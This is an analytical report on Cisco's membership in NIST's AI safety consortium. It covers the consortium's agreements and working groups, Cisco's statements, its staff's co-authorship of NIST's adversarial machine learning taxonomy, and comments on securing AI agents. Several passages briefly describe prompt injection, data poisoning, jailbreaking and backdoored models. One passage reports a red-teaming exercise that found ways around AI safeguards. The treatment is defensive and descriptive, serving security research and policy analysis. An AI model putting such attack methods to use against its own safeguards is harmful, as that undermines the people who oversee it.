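# Cisco's membership in NIST's US AI Safety Institute Consortium

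## What Cisco joined in February 2024 and what it said

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) was a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that did joint research on AI safety with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST launched it in February 2024 alongside the US AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body meant to test advanced AI and write guidance. Cisco Systems, a major maker of computer networking equipment, was one of the consortium's more than 200 initial members. So was Robust Intelligence, an AI security start-up that Cisco bought later that year. The institute has since changed its name, and NIST now runs the consortium as the NIST AI Consortium, with a wider scope.

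### From the executive order to the launch

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required NIST to write guidance on generative AI to go with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks released that January. NIST also had to produce guidance on watermarking AI-generated content, benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, and environments for testing them. The administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November at the UK's AI Safety Summit. A day later NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium to support the institute, and said it would "rely heavily" on industry and other outside groups to carry out the order.

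NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a formal notice published the same day, sets out the terms of entry. An applicant had to send a letter of interest describing its intended role, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would use. NIST would choose from the complete letters "on a first come, first served basis". Those chosen had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract under which an outside organization does joint research with a federal laboratory. Members could offer expertise in any of seventeen areas, from AI governance to red-teaming (testing an AI system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave). They could also offer models and data, infrastructure, or rooms for workshops and visiting researchers.

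These rules did not require applicants to pass any test of their own products or safety practices. Admission meant that NIST had accepted an offer of help, and the agency warned applicants that it could not guarantee it would use every product they proposed.

NIST first asked for letters by 2 December 2023 but kept accepting them until 15 January 2024, by which time it had more than 600, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). About 200 organizations got in, as Crouse (2024) reported in *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*. Because the published rule was order of arrival, this ratio of about one in three is weak evidence that NIST judged Cisco or anyone else to be better than the organizations left out.

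The department named the institute's first leaders on 7 February 2024: Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium the next day. The institute's work could not be "done in a bubble separate from industry", Raimondo told reporters, according to FedScoop's *Commerce launches AI safety consortium with more than 200 stakeholders*. In the launch release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's

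*Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* lists the consortium's planned work: guidance on how to red-team AI systems, measure what they can do, manage their risks, keep them safe and secure, and watermark the content they generate.

### Two entries on the member list

NIST's first member list, in alphabetical order, has separate entries for Cisco Systems and Robust Intelligence. It also includes the leading AI developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Other members include Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, the tractor maker Deere & Company, the New York Public Library, dozens of universities, and civil society groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Fair Housing Alliance. NIST marked five members as provisional, but not Cisco or Robust Intelligence. The list gives no roles, contacts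 or projects, so a reader cannot tell whether a member sent a team of engineers or one person to an occasional meeting.

Cisco was much larger than Robust Intelligence and sold a wider range of products. Cisco's *FY24 Purpose Report* (2024), its yearly account of its social and environmental work, lists revenue of $53.8 billion and a staff of 90,400. The company sold networking, security and video-meeting products, and tools for monitoring computer systems. Robust Intelligence worked only on protecting AI models. Cisco credits it with automated red-teaming and an "AI Firewall". Its platform addressed threats including prompt injection (slipping instructions into the text a model reads), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and jailbreaking (getting a model to drop its safeguards).

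Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence a couple of years before buying it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024), so it probably already held a stake when both companies joined AISIC. Cisco announced the purchase on 26 August 2024, according to its list of acquisitions. It did not disclose the price.

Cisco's own pages give different dates for the close of the deal. Cisco added an update dated 24 September 2024 to the top of its original announcement, *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), saying that it had completed the purchase. A later product page gives October as the date of the acquisition. The update is the better evidence because Cisco wrote it as the deal closed. Anything Robust Intelligence did as a member of AISIC before 24 September was therefore the work of a separate company.

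### What the two announcements contain

Cisco announced its membership in a short blog post by Krysten Jenci, a director of public policy in its government affairs department. Most of the post's text comes from elsewhere. The opening paragraph, on joining more than 200 "stakeholders" in a Commerce Department initiative, matches the opening of the release Robust Intelligence (2024) published on 8 February almost word for word. It also closely matches a statement by SIIA, a software trade association, and *RTI announces participation in Department of Commerce consortium dedicated to AI safety*, by RTI International, a nonprofit research institute in North Carolina. Cisco and Robust Intelligence also reprinted the same statement by Raimondo.

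The Commerce Department wrote that friendly nations would help develop "interoperable and effective tools for safety". The versions from Cisco, Robust Intelligence and RTI omit the word "tools" and describe those nations as "setting interoperable and effective safety around the world". Three organizations are unlikely to have made that mistake independently. Members probably worked from a ready-made draft, which would be normal for a launch of this size, and the contract's rules on public statements may have encouraged them to stay close to it. Whatever the reason, the shared paragraphs are not evidence of what Cisco in particular meant to do.

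Both companies' announcements are also vaguer than the department's. They omit its list of planned work, from red-teaming to watermarking, and its stated aim of founding a "new measurement science in AI safety".

Apart from the common text, Cisco's post consists of one statement by Nicole Isaac, its vice president of global public policy. Isaac said that a "holistic, simplified approach" would help the country realize the benefits of AI safely, and cited Cisco's "over a decade of experience deploying AI at scale". Isaac also said that the company "proudly endorses the mission of AISIC" and would work with NIST and the other members to "maintain a commitment" to transparency, fairness, accountability, reliability, security and privacy.

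Those six values are Cisco's own Responsible AI Principles, which the company adopted in 2022, so Isaac was pledging to keep to a position that Cisco already held. He even gave them in the same order in which Cisco lists them elsewhere. Isaac also used the verbs "endorse" and "collaborate", but attached neither to anything that anyone could later check, such as a dataset, a test method or a number of staff. On 13 February, Crouse quoted the opening of the statement as one made to NIST, alongside a similar one from Meta. Cisco's statement was probably a supportive line for a government launch.

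Robust Intelligence had more to say for itself. Its speaker was Hyrum Anderson, then its chief technology officer, who argued that AI safety and security would take "new tactics designed specifically for this technology". Anderson said that the company would "contribute our collective expertise to advance industry standards". That is still loose, but it does identify a kind of work, and the company backed it with a record:

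- It was a founding member of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods that attackers use against AI systems.
- It had worked with partners on the AI Risk Database, an open-source project.
- It had co-authored NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.
- It contributed regularly to the threat lists of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, including its top ten risks for applications built on large language models.

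Everything on that list predates the consortium. It shows that Robust Intelligence had relevant people and a working relationship with NIST before it joined, which makes its promise to contribute more believable than a bare endorsement would be. It does not show what the company planned to do as a member. Anderson's argument also had a commercial side, since Robust Intelligence sold tactics designed specifically for AI.

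Neither Cisco nor Robust Intelligence mentioned any of the five working groups that divided up AISIC's research plan. This omission means little, because NIST and the Commerce Department did not mention working groups in their launch releases either. It is more telling that neither company said who would do the work. Each quoted an executive, whereas RTI, which used the same template, said that Emily Hadley, a research data scientist, would lead its part. Neither company promised a deliverable or a date, although NIST had asked every applicant to describe its role and technical contribution in its letter of interest. If Cisco's letter followed those instructions, it was more specific than Cisco's public statement.

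NIST had also invited public comments on its tasks under the executive order, and most arrived around 2 February 2024. NIST lists submissions from several security companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and HiddenLayer, but none from Cisco or Robust Intelligence. Their absence doesn't prove indifference, because trade associations also filed comments and a company can comment through one of those. But it leaves the February announcements as the main public record of what the two companies intended.

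### Cisco's later statements in 2024

Cisco's publications from the rest of 2024 appear to mention the consortium clearly only once, in half a sentence of the *FY24 Purpose Report*, released shortly before the company's 40th anniversary. Cisco wrote that it "participates in" the NIST consortium and the Seoul AI Business Pledge, "among others". The same paragraph also covers the Vatican-led Rome Call for AI Ethics, the European Union's AI Pact, and chief executive Chuck Robbins's seat on a Homeland Security advisory board.

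Cisco introduced the paragraph as an account of its "advocacy with governments and regulators", which fits with a launch statement that came from its public policy office. Two pages later, Cisco describes a playbook for handling AI security incidents that it developed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other companies, but it credits no such product to AISIC. The consortium was only months old and research on measurement is slow, so the lack of a product in 2024 is not damning, but the report confirms only that Cisco was still a member.

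Two other texts that might have mentioned the consortium do not. One is the blog post in which Cisco's chief legal officer, Dev Stahlkopf, welcomed the EU AI Pact and reviewed the company's other AI commitments. The post was for a European occasion, which may explain the omission. The other is the announcement of the Robust Intelligence purchase, where the omission is more surprising because Cisco was buying a fellow member. Cisco told customers that the start-up's tests matched industry and regulatory standards "like OWASP and MITRE ATLAS", both on Robust Intelligence's own February list. It did not mention NIST or say what would happen to the start-up's separate membership in AISIC.

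Readers searching Cisco's site for this period can also easily confuse AISIC with the AI-Enabled ICT Workforce Consortium, which Cisco launched in April 2024 and leads. Cisco's *Leading Companies Launch Consortium to Address AI's Impact on the Technology Workforce* (2024) announced the group, which studies how AI will change technology jobs. The Commerce Department had some input into the group, but it is not part of NIST's work on AI safety. Cisco gave it far more space in the Purpose Report than it gave AISIC, and included the findings of a published study.

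Cisco did publicly support the institute itself. On 21 October 2024 it was among more than 60 organizations that signed a letter to congressional leaders from ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group. The signers asked Congress to pass a law authorizing and funding the institute before the end of the year, and pointed to bills that committees in both chambers had already advanced. They said NIST was working "in close partnership with a cross-section of stakeholders", but did not name the consortium. The letter is good evidence that Cisco wanted the institute to last, but it doesn't show what Cisco did as a consortium member, since Juniper Networks and Palo Alto Networks also signed it and neither was on NIST's first list of members.

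## What the agreement required and what the working groups did

Once NIST had accepted its letter of interest, an organization joined AISIC by signing the consortium's CRADA. Cisco's signed copy is not public, so the best public guide to what Cisco and Robust Intelligence agreed to is NIST's template, which dates from December 2023, two months before the launch. Cisco could have negotiated changes, although NIST was signing up more than 200 organizations at once and had good reason to use the same text for all of them.

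### From the letter to the project team

NIST told applicants to leave proprietary information out of their letters of interest and warned that it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary. A company would therefore have a weak case for calling its letter a trade secret, and a public-records request might produce Cisco's letter.

The CRADA also required each member to name a principal investigator, the person responsible for its share of the research, and a project team. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, issued in July 2026 for the renamed consortium, specify that everyone who contributes through a member must be named in its agreement, including people who help informally or temporarily and people who assist with the research without dealing with NIST. A new team member cannot contribute until NIST returns a signed amendment.

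If Cisco completed the standard form, its signed agreement names the people it put forward. That would answer a question its launch post left open, although being named in the agreement does not prove that a person did much.

Members also said which working groups they wanted to join. NIST made the final decision, and under the template, each member was expected to take part in at least one. Cisco and Robust Intelligence signed up as separate companies, so under the standard terms each would have had its own team and assignments.

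### A small fee and an open-ended contribution

The template required a fee of $1,000 a year and an intellectual contribution. The agreement runs until 15 January 2029. If a member signed in early February 2024, paid its first fee on joining and owed another each 15 January, it would pay $5,000 through 2028. A sixth fee, if due on the agreement's last day, would bring the total to $6,000, and either total is about three or four seconds of Cisco's revenue in fiscal 2024.

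The low fee suited a consortium that wanted universities and small nonprofits as well as banks and chipmakers, but paying it is almost no evidence of a large company's commitment. The main expense of membership was staff time, which members had to fund themselves because NIST paid them nothing. This is normal for a CRADA, because federal law allows a laboratory to contribute people, equipment and facilities to the joint work, but not to give its partner money.

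Members also could not expect to own the consortium's inventions, because the AISIC template dedicated them to the public domain, where anyone, including a competitor, could use them. In an ordinary CRADA, a company can usually negotiate a license to inventions that the laboratory's staff make. The public-domain rule suited a group trying to establish common methods of measurement, but it also gave a company that sells AI security tools a reason to keep its most valuable research out of the working groups and bring problems and general expertise instead.

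### What members could test, publish and say

The template excluded national-security testing of specific models from the consortium's work. That testing was the job of the US AI Safety Institute itself. In June 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, presented plans to NIST's outside advisory committee for a "new government capability to directly test frontier models", starting with abilities that could threaten national security. The institute would share its findings with the developers. Her slides were published with those of Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*. Consortium members could help work out how to do such tests. Cisco's membership does not show that it examined an unreleased model for the government, or that the government examined one of Cisco's.

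The template ruled out any endorsement of products by NIST, so membership did not mean that NIST had approved anything Cisco sells. A mention of the consortium in a sales document is therefore no evidence that a product is certified.

The restriction on publication matters most for anyone tracing a member's work, because members could not disclose results until NIST had published the collective results. If a Cisco engineer helped design a test in a working group, for instance, Cisco could not present the test at a conference or describe its findings in a blog post until NIST released the group's work. If NIST was slow to publish, or never did, the engineer's work stayed unpublished too. Even after publication, a collective report might not identify each member's contribution.

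The template also contained wording that NIST had approved in advance for public statements. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, followed this wording closely in its announcement, which refers to "proven, scalable, and interoperable measurements and methodologies". Cisco and Robust Intelligence used the shared launch text instead.

In practice, the rule left members some room to make their own statements in 2024. MLCommons also said that its AI safety working group, formed the previous November, would drive its part in the consortium, and that few organizations were better suited to lead on standard ways of measuring AI safety. The amended agreement of 2026 is stricter. According to NIST, it limits members to one set statement, though they may repost NIST's announcements and submit an opinion article for clearance.

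### Five groups for the executive order's tasks

AISIC divided its research plan among five working groups. Tabassi, who by then was NIST's chief AI advisor, told the advisory committee that the groups "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the executive order. Their subjects correspond to jobs that the order had given NIST:

- **Risk management for generative AI.** This group's subject was the generative AI guidance that was to go with the AI Risk Management Framework.
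- **Synthetic content.** The task here was guidance on authenticating, labeling and detecting content that AI has made or altered. It included ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.
- **Capability evaluations.** This group's subject was the order's benchmarks and test environments, especially for abilities that could cause harm.
- **Red-teaming.** The order called for guidelines that developers could apply to their own systems.
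- **Safety and security.** This group dealt with managing the risks of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that people could also turn to seriously harmful ends.

The red-teaming group was closest to what Robust Intelligence sold, and the safety and security group also fits Cisco's products. This is not evidence that Cisco was assigned to either group, however, and NIST made the final decision on assignments.

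The five groups covered less than NIST had first proposed. Its 2023 notice listed nine areas of work for the consortium. They included AI workforce skills, how people make sense of AI, and the dependencies among the companies that build, supply and use a system. None of these had its own working group.

The timetable was tight, with the deadlines Tabassi listed under the order running from June 2024 to January 2025. NIST published drafts on generative AI risk, secure software development and synthetic content in April 2024, less than three months after it announced the consortium's members. It had also been running a separate public working group on generative AI since June 2023. The consortium's new groups can have had only a limited part in those drafts, but they had more chance to influence the revisions and later work.

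### The December 2024 plenary

The members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* dates the event to 7 December. Werner (2024), in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, dates it to 3 December and describes a members-only event with remote attendance available. BABL AI, a consortium member that audits AI systems, published that account on 9 December. 3 December is more likely, since it was a Tuesday and 7 December was a Saturday.

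By then the consortium had more than 290 members. NIST named three subjects on which members had given presentations:

- The first was a voluntary reporting template, a form that organizations could use to share data and analysis about how they manage the risks of generative AI. It was meant to go with NIST's generative AI profile, the companion to the risk framework.
- Members also reported on how to evaluate whether foundation models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They had looked at ways of assessing a model's abilities, at threat modeling (working out who might do harm, and how) and at the design of the evaluations.
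- The third subject was safeguards against deliberate misuse, including misuse of models that a company runs as an online service. Here members set out difficulties and next steps.

This work addresses hard questions and fits the research plan. As NIST described it, the chemical and biological project also stayed within the template's limits, because it dealt with evaluation methods rather than testing a particular company's model. But NIST describes work in progress: "key findings" on reporting, "paths to advance" a science, and an assessment of challenges. The summary does not link to a finished template, a set of tests or a report from any of the five groups. It does not name the members who did the work, so it does not show whether Cisco took part in any of the three projects.

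Werner adds little on substance. BABL AI's consultant praised NIST's staff and called the consortium a "persistent space" where outside organizations could work together on evaluation and safety. The consultant is a favorable source whose employer was advertising its own participation, but the comments are at least direct evidence that members met and worked with NIST's staff.

### Looking for the consortium in NIST's publications

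A published report crediting a working group would be better evidence of output than a meeting summary. NIST published on the groups' subjects, but two of its main documents from this period credit others.

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, which NIST approved in November 2024, covers almost exactly the same subject as the synthetic content group. It surveys digital watermarks, records of where a file came from, and software for detecting AI-made material, and finds that researchers have not yet fully examined how well many of these techniques work. In the acknowledgments, NIST thanks "the community" and a list of its staff and guest researchers, but does not name the consortium. The summary mentions public feedback and "consultations with diverse stakeholders", who may well have included consortium members.

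The second document is NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, the subject of the safety and security group. NIST issued a revised draft on 15 January 2025, about six weeks after the plenary. It included appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on methods for evaluating models, both close to what members had discussed in Maryland. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits the improvements to comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The overlap makes it plausible that the consortium had some influence but doesn't establish it, since those experts had commented on the July 2024 draft in a process open to the public.

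A later report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), does explicitly credit the consortium. It examines how organizations monitor AI systems once people are using them. CAISI, as the US AI Safety Institute has been called since June 2025, published it in March 2026. The researchers held three workshops in April and May 2025, two with outside experts and federal agencies and then a larger one with the consortium. Meanwhile, they collected 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments by theme, and the team classified excerpts from the papers the same way.

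The resulting report divides monitoring into six kinds, including whether a system still works as intended, how secure it is against attack, and how it affects people on a large scale. The report also lists obstacles, such as companies' reluctance or inability to share information about incidents, and records practitioners' repeated calls for more guidance. Rao and colleagues present these gaps and open questions as their main contribution, and they do not offer a tested method of monitoring.

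The consortium's documented contribution was expert opinion from one workshop. The acknowledgments thank the NIST staff who moderated the consortium's breakout groups and, as a group, the roughly 200 participants from industry and universities across all three workshops. They name three outside reviewers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, but do not name Cisco or any other company. Cisco's security business gives it an obvious interest in the subject, but the acknowledgments do not show whether it sent anyone.

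### How visible the work was

When NIST renamed the consortium at the end of May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had been "unclear what the organization has been doing" for its first two years, because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had not done so although it promised in its 2023 notice that the work would be "open and transparent" and repeated the promise in its first set of answers to applicants.

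FedScoop slightly overstated the case. The research plan in the template had set out goals, the plenary summary had been on NIST's website since December 2024, and the monitoring report had come out less than three months before the renaming. But FedScoop was right on the main point. A summary of one meeting and a credit for one workshop are a thin public record for a body of nearly 300 organizations, and an outsider can't tell from them what any of the five groups did from month to month.

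The publication rule barred members from releasing results before NIST did, which partly explains the lack of published work. The absence of a Cisco paper about its consortium research is therefore weak evidence that Cisco did none. The rule also made the promised openness depend almost entirely on NIST, because members could not publish their results if the agency did not.

Members could still say how they were taking part, despite the ban on disclosing results. RTI had named its lead researcher at the launch, and BABL AI named the consultant it sent to the plenary. The LF AI & Data Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source AI, gave more detail. In a post on its website, White, Malaika and colleagues listed the five working groups and said that people from the foundation's generative AI community had joined all of them. Cisco could probably have published the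 same kind of information without revealing any research. NIST, which decided the assignments and held every member's list of named staff, could have published it for the whole consortium.

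## What work with NIST can be traced to Cisco

Cisco and people who now work for it have worked with NIST in several ways since 2023, but some of that work may have happened outside the consortium. A public document that names Cisco, Robust Intelligence or a member of their staff is evidence that Cisco worked with NIST, and it is stronger evidence if NIST wrote it than if Cisco did. The document shows what Cisco did as a member only if it also attributes the work to the consortium.

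This test will miss some real work because members could not disclose results before NIST did, but it avoids counting everything Cisco did with NIST as a product of its membership.

### No public record of a working group

No known record places Cisco or Robust Intelligence in any of AISIC's five working groups. Such a record would be the most direct evidence of their work with NIST. NIST's member list (2024) gives names without group assignments, and neither company has announced which groups it joined, though another member, the LF AI & Data Foundation, has. The two companies' products don't reliably indicate their groups either.

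### The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

The best-documented work is NIST AI 100-2, a reference guide to attacks on machine learning systems and the defenses against them. Its two original authors, Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST, released a draft titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* for public comment in March 2023.

The finished first edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, has four authors. The two new ones, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, are listed under Robust Intelligence. NIST's editorial board approved the text on 2 January 2024, more than a month before the consortium's launch, so the first edition cannot be consortium work.

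The taxonomy first separates predictive AI, such as a system that recognizes road signs, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It then sorts attacks by when they happen in a system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge of the system. An attacker may want to make a system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to make a model produce harmful material that its developer meant to block.

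A few examples show how the sorting works:

- In an evasion attack, someone alters what a finished model sees, for instance by changing a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a speed limit.
- A poisoning attack comes earlier, while the model is still learning from its training data.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will later read, and so never has to deal with the model directly.

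The paper also describes defenses and their limits. It is meant to give the field a common vocabulary so that teams can understand each other's test results.

NIST published the second edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, on 24 March 2025. It expanded the material on generative AI and added an index that gives each type of attack a fixed number. Prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.018, and a company or standards body can cite that number instead of writing its own definition. The edition also added sections on benchmarks and on the security of AI agents (systems that can take actions on their own), which together fill only about a page. The 2024 edition already had a section on supply chain attacks, which reach a system through the outside models or data it is built on, though Cisco called them "an entirely new arsenal" in a blog post about the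 update.

Anderson and Fordyce are again on the title page, this time under Cisco. NIST replaced the file on 1 April 2025 so that the affiliations would "reflect recent corporate acquisitions", according to Vassilev and colleagues' publication record. The version from the week before presumably still listed them under Robust Intelligence, six months after Cisco bought it.

Two of the first edition's four authors, and two of the second edition's six, came from Robust Intelligence or Cisco. Both editions state that the authors contributed equally, so these authors account for a substantial share of an official publication. This is much better evidence of technical work than anything in Cisco's launch statement.

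The evidence that the second edition was consortium work is stronger than for the first, but still weak. Its two new authors were Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute, which the consortium was set up to support, so Cisco's staff did work directly with the institute. But the authors don't mention the consortium when they thank people who commented on the draft and colleagues at NIST and the two institutes. NIST didn't mention it in its release either, and credited partners from the institutes, industry and academia. Some of the experts the authors consulted may well have belonged to the consortium, but the simpler explanation is that a partnership from 2023 continued and added two people.

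### A red-teaming event in October 2024

A security system from Robust Intelligence was also among the targets of a NIST exercise held a month after Cisco completed the purchase, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. About 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a video avatar generator from Synthesia. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. The results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons.

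In their own account, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organizers describe an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" and four unnamed owners of AI models. They recruited the attackers from the top scorers in an earlier online contest with 457 participants. Two teams then tried to make the systems fail in six categories of risk and judged how useful NIST's generative AI profile was as a guide to testing. The paper gives no results for individual products, including Robust Intelligence's system.

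If The Decoder is right, Robust Intelligence gave NIST's testers a product to attack, but there is no sign that it did so as a member of AISIC. Kennedy and colleagues do not mention the consortium, and they explain that the models' owners applied to take part and that the organizers judged each application against set criteria. Robust Intelligence and Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the event, were both members of AISIC, and the profile was the subject of one of the consortium's working groups.

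### The Generative AI Program

On 1 April 2026 Cisco published a post called "Building Trust in Generative AI Together: Cisco's Role in the NIST GenAI Program". Krysten Jenci, who had also written the consortium announcement in 2024, wrote it with Matt Rodgers, who works on AI strategy and engineering.

The program is a set of public tests run by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory for researchers around the world. Much of it is a contest between systems that generate content such as text and systems that detect whether a person or a machine made it. Generators do well when they fool the detectors, so progress on either side makes the task harder for the other. In slides for a May 2025 workshop, NIST described a first stage that covers only whether content came from a human or an AI, and a second that also covers whether it is believable.

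According to NIST's *GenAI* page, a separate challenge measures how well AI can write unit tests, which are small programs that check whether another program works. NIST's evaluation plan sets out 50 programming tasks, 40 of which can be solved in 15 lines of Python or fewer. For each task, NIST runs the submitted tests on three programs. One is correct, one contains a planted error, and one lacks checks for the wrong kind of input. A good set of tests should pass the first program and catch the faults in the other two.

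Cisco's post has "Cisco's Role" in its title but mostly describes the program. Jenci and Rodgers write of "participating in this work" and "contributing to shared benchmarks", but they do not say which challenge Cisco entered, if any, or whether it supplied a generator, a detector or something else. They name no Cisco model and give no score. NIST has published results from the program, including those for the text contest, which Iyer, Seo and colleagues reported in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, but Jenci and Rodgers do not cite any.

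The post also makes the tests sound more relevant to Cisco's customers than they are. Jenci and Rodgers discuss AI outputs in energy, water and government, where mistakes can affect infrastructure and public safety. The code challenge uses what NIST calls "elementary-level" Python. That may be a sensible place to start, but a good score would be little evidence that an AI system is safe to use in a power station.

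Cisco did not need to belong to the consortium to take part, because NIST opened the code challenge to anyone willing to follow the rules. The post does not mention the consortium. It is reasonable evidence that Cisco had some involvement in the program, since a company is unlikely to make that up on its own website, but not of any particular contribution.

### Comments on the security of AI agents

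Cisco's next documented contribution was a formal comment responding to a January 2026 request by CAISI, the renamed institute, for public advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers systems that combine at least one generative model with software that lets it use tools and act on the world. CAISI asked about three kinds of risk: attacks through the data an agent reads or learns from, models with hidden backdoors, and models that no one has tampered with but that still do damage by pursuing the wrong goal.

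CAISI grouped its questions under five headings: what threats are specific to agents, which security practices work, how to assess a particular system, how to limit and monitor the places where agents act, and where research and cooperation with government would help most. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup from the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, lists Cisco's comment (NIST-2025-0035-0402) as addressing all five and Intel's as addressing only the last.

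Wallsten and Oh Lam draw ten lessons from more than 80 substantive comments, but they do not name Cisco in any of the lessons or summarize its recommendations. Most commenters wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing frameworks rather than start a new one. Cisco may well have agreed, but the roundup does not give its position. Cisco's own comment is the place to check, since NIST promised to post all relevant comments received by the deadline without redaction.

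Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, filed its own comment, which does not necessarily reflect Cisco's views. It addressed more of the detailed questions, including all nine that CAISI had marked as priorities for people short of time. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Splunk among the companies recommending that agents have only the access they need, work in isolated environments and operate under controls while running. They also list it among those who considered standards for logging and monitoring agents underdeveloped, a view that may be correct but also suits a company that sells monitoring tools.

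Anyone could respond to the request, so filing a comment was a modest step and not consortium work. Cisco's security competitors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike also filed comments. NIST said in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that the responses would inform voluntary guidelines and its own research, which leaves open how much weight any one comment will carry.

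The taxonomy may have had more influence here than Cisco's comment. CAISI's request cited the taxonomy as one of NIST's existing resources on the subject, so Cisco was answering questions that drew on a document two of its employees had helped write.

### "Co-authors" of NIST's frameworks

Cisco has used this record to sell its products. When it launched AI Defense, a product that tests AI models and blocks attacks on them, on 15 January 2025, it told customers that it had been "actively involved in developing AI security industry standards", including NIST's (Cisco, 2025). Only the first edition of the taxonomy was out by then, and Anderson and Fordyce had written their part of it while working for Robust Intelligence. The second edition was probably under way, so the claim had some basis, but much of the experience behind it came with Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence.

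A page on Cisco's website goes further, describing the company's researchers "as co-authors to the NIST, OWASP, and MITRE ATLAS frameworks" and adding that Cisco builds "these robust standards" into its products. The title pages support part of the first claim, as they show that two Cisco employees co-wrote a NIST publication. One of them, Anderson, had led the technical side of the company that Cisco bought.

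"The NIST framework" is the wrong name for the taxonomy, however. A customer would probably take it to mean the AI Risk Management Framework or the Cybersecurity Framework, and co-authorship of the taxonomy is not evidence that Cisco wrote either. The taxonomy is also not a standard. Vassilev and colleagues call it voluntary guidance and hope that it will "inform other standards". A product can use its vocabulary, but the taxonomy contains no test that a product could pass.

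The title pages don't show whether Cisco's staff co-wrote documents for OWASP, the software security nonprofit, or MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI. In February 2024, Robust Intelligence claimed co-authorship only of the taxonomy, and looser ties to the other two organizations. Cisco's website claims authorship for all three. Cisco's staff may have co-written documents for OWASP and MITRE ATLAS since then, but the page does not cite any.

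Cisco (2026) described the work more accurately in slides for its 2026 customer conference, crediting its AI security team with "experience in collaborative projects with NIST, MITRE, OWASP". The taxonomy is enough to support the mention of NIST.

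## How the consortium changed and what a member had to do to stay

NIST has changed the consortium's terms twice since Cisco joined. It issued a revised agreement in early 2025, and in May 2026 it gave the group a new name and scope and asked members to sign an amendment. The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 did not change anything Cisco had signed, because the institute is an office inside NIST, while the consortium is a set of research agreements between NIST and outside organizations.

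### The March 2025 agreement

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the consortium's research plan. A new order kept the institute but called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In March, WIRED reported that NIST had given the institute's partners similar new instructions. EMEA Tribune also ran the story, as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*.

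NIST cut "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them instead to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also dropped the development of tools for labeling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It asked one working group to provide testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

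One researcher at a partner organization, who would not be named for fear of reprisal, told WIRED that algorithms could now discriminate by income or other traits without anyone checking. Another asked what it means for humans to flourish. Both were reacting to the new wording, not reporting its effects, and WIRED was unsure whether it would change most researchers' work.

*AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) makes a stronger version of the critics' case. Smith, who directs a responsible AI program at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that fairness is partly about whether a product works. Smith and colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. When users wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English, the responses showed 9% less comprehension and 25% more demeaning content. In another study, only 16% of the financial analysts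 in AI-generated images were women, compared with about 44% of actual analysts in the United States. Researchers can measure gaps like these, so Smith considers it political to dismiss the subject as ideological.

That is a good argument for a measurement agency to study fairness, but it does not show that any consortium project stopped. The administration's preferred subject can also be measured. WIRED cited a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show people right-leaning views.

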